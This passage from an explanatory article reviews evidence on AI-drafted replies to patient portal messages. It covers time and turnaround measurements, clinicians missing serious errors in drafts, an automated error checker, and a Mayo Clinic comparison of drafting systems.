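None of the Stanford differences was statistically significant, nor was the drop in writing time at San Diego or the four-second difference in the Dutch totals. The Dutch figures are medians, so the parts don't add up to the total. The increases in reading time at San Diego and in the Netherlands were significant. Before the pilot, San Diego physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading a message and 70 seconds answering it. The percentages in the table come to about six more seconds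 of reading and four fewer of writing for them.

Clinicians wrote more in the same amount of time. Replies at San Diego became 17.9% longer, and Dutch replies that kept part of a draft typically had 54 words, versus 34 for those written from scratch. Whether the extra length is a benefit depends on what was added, and neither group of researchers asked patients for their view.

The San Diego pilot had the strongest design of the three because the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to get the drafts immediately or after three weeks. But they planned it to detect a 20% saving. Their result for writing time is compatible with anything from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase, so they could have missed a modest saving. The Dutch comparison is weaker because clinicians chose when to use a draft.

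*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies, all American. Only seven took place in live record systems, and all seven tested Epic's tool with GPT-4. Average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%, and the review found no strong evidence that drafts save time. *Poetic or Prosaic?* reports that clinicians at another site used 11% of the 21,073 drafts they saw. Their use declined over time, even though they said the drafts saved them time.

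Clinicians' feelings about the drafts have been much more positive than the measured results. In a Stanford pilot, their average score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and their exhaustion score fell by about a sixth. These improvements would be worthwhile even if the drafts saved no time, since starting a reply may be the tiring part. But the average clinician in the pilot used only about nine drafts in five weeks, which seems far too few to make anyone noticeably less exhausted. Fewer than half the participants completed both surveys, and there was no comparison group. Some of the improvement probably came from enthusiasm for the project or a quieter month.

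### Faster answers and evening work

Two larger studies measured turnaround time, which is how long the patient waits for a reply. It is a poor measure of clinicians' work, because a message that takes two minutes to answer may have sat in the inbox for a day.

The New York health system that used 19.4% of its drafts reported that turnaround times were 6.76% shorter with AI. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* counts more than 55,000 messages. Use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. However, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* also reports that the software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

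Those unused drafts could take up a lot of clinicians' time. The researchers estimated that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent on a message, according to TechTarget, though they couldn't tell whether clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. In the Dutch results, reading took 19 seconds longer, which suggests a much smaller increase. The 135% figure is more believable for messages that need no reply, such as a thank-you, which a clinician could otherwise close in a few seconds.

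The largest study so far appeared in October 2026 and covered 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center. Yesil (2026) summarizes it in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer after the hospital introduced Epic's drafts in December 2024, but 29.5% shorter when clinicians used a draft. Overton (2026) included only the shorter turnaround in the headline, *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*.

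Both can be true if clinicians choose drafts mainly for messages they would have answered quickly anyway. A doctor can quickly confirm that a form is ready, with or without AI, but she has to read the chart before answering a complicated question about side effects. The 29.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of the draft's effect. The 8.6% may not be due to the tool either, since other things may have changed at the hospital after December 2024.

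The drafts didn't significantly change the overall share of replies that clinicians sent outside working hours. Replies that used a draft were 3.67 percentage points less likely to go out after hours when a question about test results arrived during the day, but 4.52 points more likely to go out after hours when a message arrived outside working hours. Yesil suggests that a ready-made draft makes it easier for a doctor to answer from home. This is plausible, but the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are less reliable than the size of the study suggests.

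### Which edits take longest

Poursoltan and colleagues examined how physicians changed AI drafts and how long this took. Xi (2026) reports in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* that edits to clinical interpretation took the most time per message. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because physicians made them so often.

Much of what the Dartmouth models added too freely was clinical interpretation. Correcting an explanation takes more work than deleting it, because the physician may have to open the chart, decide what the result means and write a better sentence. A count of edited sentences, such as the one used to calculate edit-F1, gives that correction the same weight as removing a pleasantry.

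Physicians who work with Tim Burdick estimate that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, according to a Dartmouth press release. Burdick guesses that clinicians should have to edit less than 30% of a draft. The release gives no measurements for either figure.

The Dutch data happen to match the 25%. When clinicians kept at least part of a short draft, the whole reply typically took 117 seconds, 25% less than the 157 seconds for a reply written from blank. The finished messages were about the same length, at 35 and 34 words. But only 53 replies kept any of a short draft, and these may have been answers to easy questions that would have taken less time anyway. Replies based on long drafts took 198 seconds.

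Burdick's 30% is harder to check because the amount of editing depends on how it is measured. When the Dutch clinicians kept part of a draft, the word overlap between the draft and their reply was 86%, which would meet his condition, but a second measure put the overlap at 51%, which would not. Either way, these replies took about as long as those written from scratch, perhaps because a physician has to check the whole draft even when changing only one word.

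### When a clinician misses an error

If checking takes most of the time, the quickest way to save time is to check less. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch mistakes in a simulated portal. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four:

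- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without changing anything. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

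The child's case shows how an error in a draft can hurt someone. Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. It can begin with vomiting and stomach pain, so general advice about a virus sounds reasonable. A parent who receives that advice from the child's own doctor has good reason to stay at home, even though the child needs emergency treatment. Only five of the physicians caught this error.

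Nothing in such a draft looks wrong. To catch the error, the physician has to read the patient's message carefully enough to think of the diagnosis herself, and a fluent answer below it makes that less likely. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the physicians less vigilant. Better models could make the problem worse in one respect, because a clinician who finds an error once a month will probably check drafts less carefully than one who finds several a day.

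The physicians in the simulation had a draft for every message, so the study didn't measure how many would have missed the same emergencies without one. Doctors may also take more care with real patients. In one live pilot in the review by Hu and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes a near-universal need for edits. But a doctor who edits a draft, for example by changing the greeting, can still leave a missed diagnosis in place.

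An earlier study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024, gives some idea of how unedited drafts might affect patients. Danielle Bitterman and colleagues had six radiation oncologists assess GPT-4's answers to questions from 100 imaginary cancer patients. The oncologists judged that 58.3% of the answers were fit to send unedited, 7.1% could have endangered the patient and 0.6% could have led to death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham*. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* attributes the errors mostly to poor clinical judgment, not wrong medical facts. GPT-4 is now very old, and a newer model might make fewer such errors.

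#### What stays in the reply

Bitterman and colleagues also compared replies that the oncologists wrote by themselves with replies they based on an AI draft. The replies based on drafts resembled the drafts more than they resembled the replies the oncologists wrote by themselves. Both the drafts and the replies based on them contained more education and advice on self-care, but less often told the patient to take direct clinical action.

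So a draft can change what a doctor recommends as well as how she words it. In this case, it seems to have led doctors to recommend less action, the opposite of what the Dartmouth results suggest. The difference may come from the patients, since a new symptom during cancer treatment calls for a visit more often than a new symptom in primary care does. If drafts in primary care propose too many tests, they could lead doctors to order more, but nobody has yet measured this in a clinic.

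Doctors sometimes replace most of a draft. In one San Diego example, a patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence. She replied that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that she would rather examine it first. The draft included the kind of premature plan that worries the Dartmouth researchers, and her review caught it, as intended.

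Bitterman told Medical Xpress (2024) that keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution". She wants hospitals to monitor the models and train clinicians to supervise them.

### Checking drafts automatically

A second model could check the draft for errors before the clinician sees it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker, built from Stanford records that linked each patient's question to the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent.

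1. The researchers made a list of 59 kinds of error, from misreading the patient's question to breaking the clinic's procedures.
2. For each new draft, the program looks up as many as five similar past messages and the replies to them, matching the physician, department and specialty.
3. A language model reads the draft with these examples and the available chart information, and decides whether it contains an error.
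4. If it does, the model chooses the kinds of error from the list and explains its choice.

A physician then reviewed 100 drafts independently. The checker flagged exactly the same errors as the physician, or correctly flagged none, in 50 drafts when it had past replies and in 33 when it didn't. The past replies helped, perhaps because they contain local information a model otherwise lacks, such as that a particular clinic sends billing questions to another office.

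The better version of the checker is still a weak safeguard. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts and the checker in only 36, so the checker missed at least 21 faulty drafts. It also reported 134 individual errors, 75 of which the physician hadn't found. If a clinic showed all of these warnings, clinicians would have more to read and would soon learn to ignore them. The 57% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary drafts, because the researchers deliberately included many that the checker had flagged.

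Past replies are also an imperfect standard, since the checker might accept omissions that busy clinicians tend to make. When Chen and colleagues' checker used past replies, a slightly larger share of the errors it reported involved drafts that were too short or lacked empathy. This is surprising because the Dartmouth drafts were long and polite, and it suggests that Stanford's drafts, or its clinicians' habits, were rather different.

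The researchers tested the checker on stored messages. That test doesn't show whether a warning would have made the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation notice the sick child, which is the more important question.

### Giving the model the whole record

Preventing errors may be easier than catching them. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, published in October 2026, compared Epic's drafts with those from the hospital's own systems at Mayo Clinic. In the hospital's systems, one model searched the patient's records, including a database for radiation treatment, and a second model, either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, then wrote the reply. Epic's tool worked from a selection of the patient's information.

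Six clinicians rated the replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them.

| | Epic | Hospital system with GPT-4.1 | Hospital system with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5, higher is better) | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Expected editing (1 to 4, lower is better) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought that about 70% of the hospital systems' replies needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's. Access to the records is a likely reason, though the systems' instructions and models probably differed too. The gap was especially large for completeness. Epic's completeness score fell by a quarter of a point for each step up in message difficulty, while the hospital systems' score stayed about the same.

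These results look far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the Dartmouth study, probably in part because the Mayo clinicians only had to find a reply acceptable, even if they would have written something different. They were also filling in a survey and didn't have to send the reply to a patient. Some replies that "needed no editing" may have contained mistakes the clinicians missed, and they agreed least with one another on whether a reply was correct.

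The researchers left out messages that depended on an earlier conversation or an attached image, which no system could have answered well. They didn't measure time, and they point out that less editing doesn't necessarily mean less work, since someone still has to verify the facts.

### Scheduling, refills and other routine messages

Drafts should be most useful where there is little to verify. In one test reviewed by Hu and colleagues, two physicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 40 questions about a chronic vein disease. They judged all 20 answers to simple administrative questions appropriate and complete, compared with 15 of the 20 answers to complex medical questions. A urology study in the same review also found that ChatGPT did better on easier questions.

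Real administrative messages are harder to answer than they look because the model often lacks access to the information needed. A draft can offer to arrange an appointment, but unless the model has access to the calendar, someone has to find a time and add it. This may be why scheduling edits took up so much of the physicians' time in Poursoltan and colleagues' study. Each edit is quick, but many are needed. The Mayo comparison excluded straightforward administrative requests, so it doesn't show whether better access to records would help with them.

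Patterns of use give some indirect support for this. At Stanford, primary care pharmacists, who presumably answer mostly questions about medication, used drafts for 44% of their replies, compared with 15% for physicians and others in similar roles. The pharmacists were also the group most likely to recommend the tool. But there were only eight of them, and their replies took about 54 seconds longer during the pilot than before it. In one of the projects that Hu and colleagues reviewed, use reached 36% in a later phase, after 17 nurses joined the 27 physicians. Nurses may find the drafts more useful because they handle more routine requests, but the review doesn't give separate figures for the two groups.

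Self-service tools may work better than drafts for many of these messages. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* notes that such tools can often handle scheduling and refill requests, or automate part of the work. A patient who can pick an appointment from a calendar doesn't need a reply, which saves the clinic more time than even a perfect draft would.

Epic's tool sorts messages into categories such as paperwork, test results and medications, so a hospital could offer drafts only for the simplest ones, but a message in a routine category can still require a medical decision. One San Diego patient, who had lost a lot of weight on a prescription drug, mentioned that the pharmacy had the 1.75 mg dose. The tool drafted a reply offering to prescribe that dose and suggesting an appointment to discuss the change. The physician worried that the dose was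 fairly high and that the patient couldn't split it, and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects.
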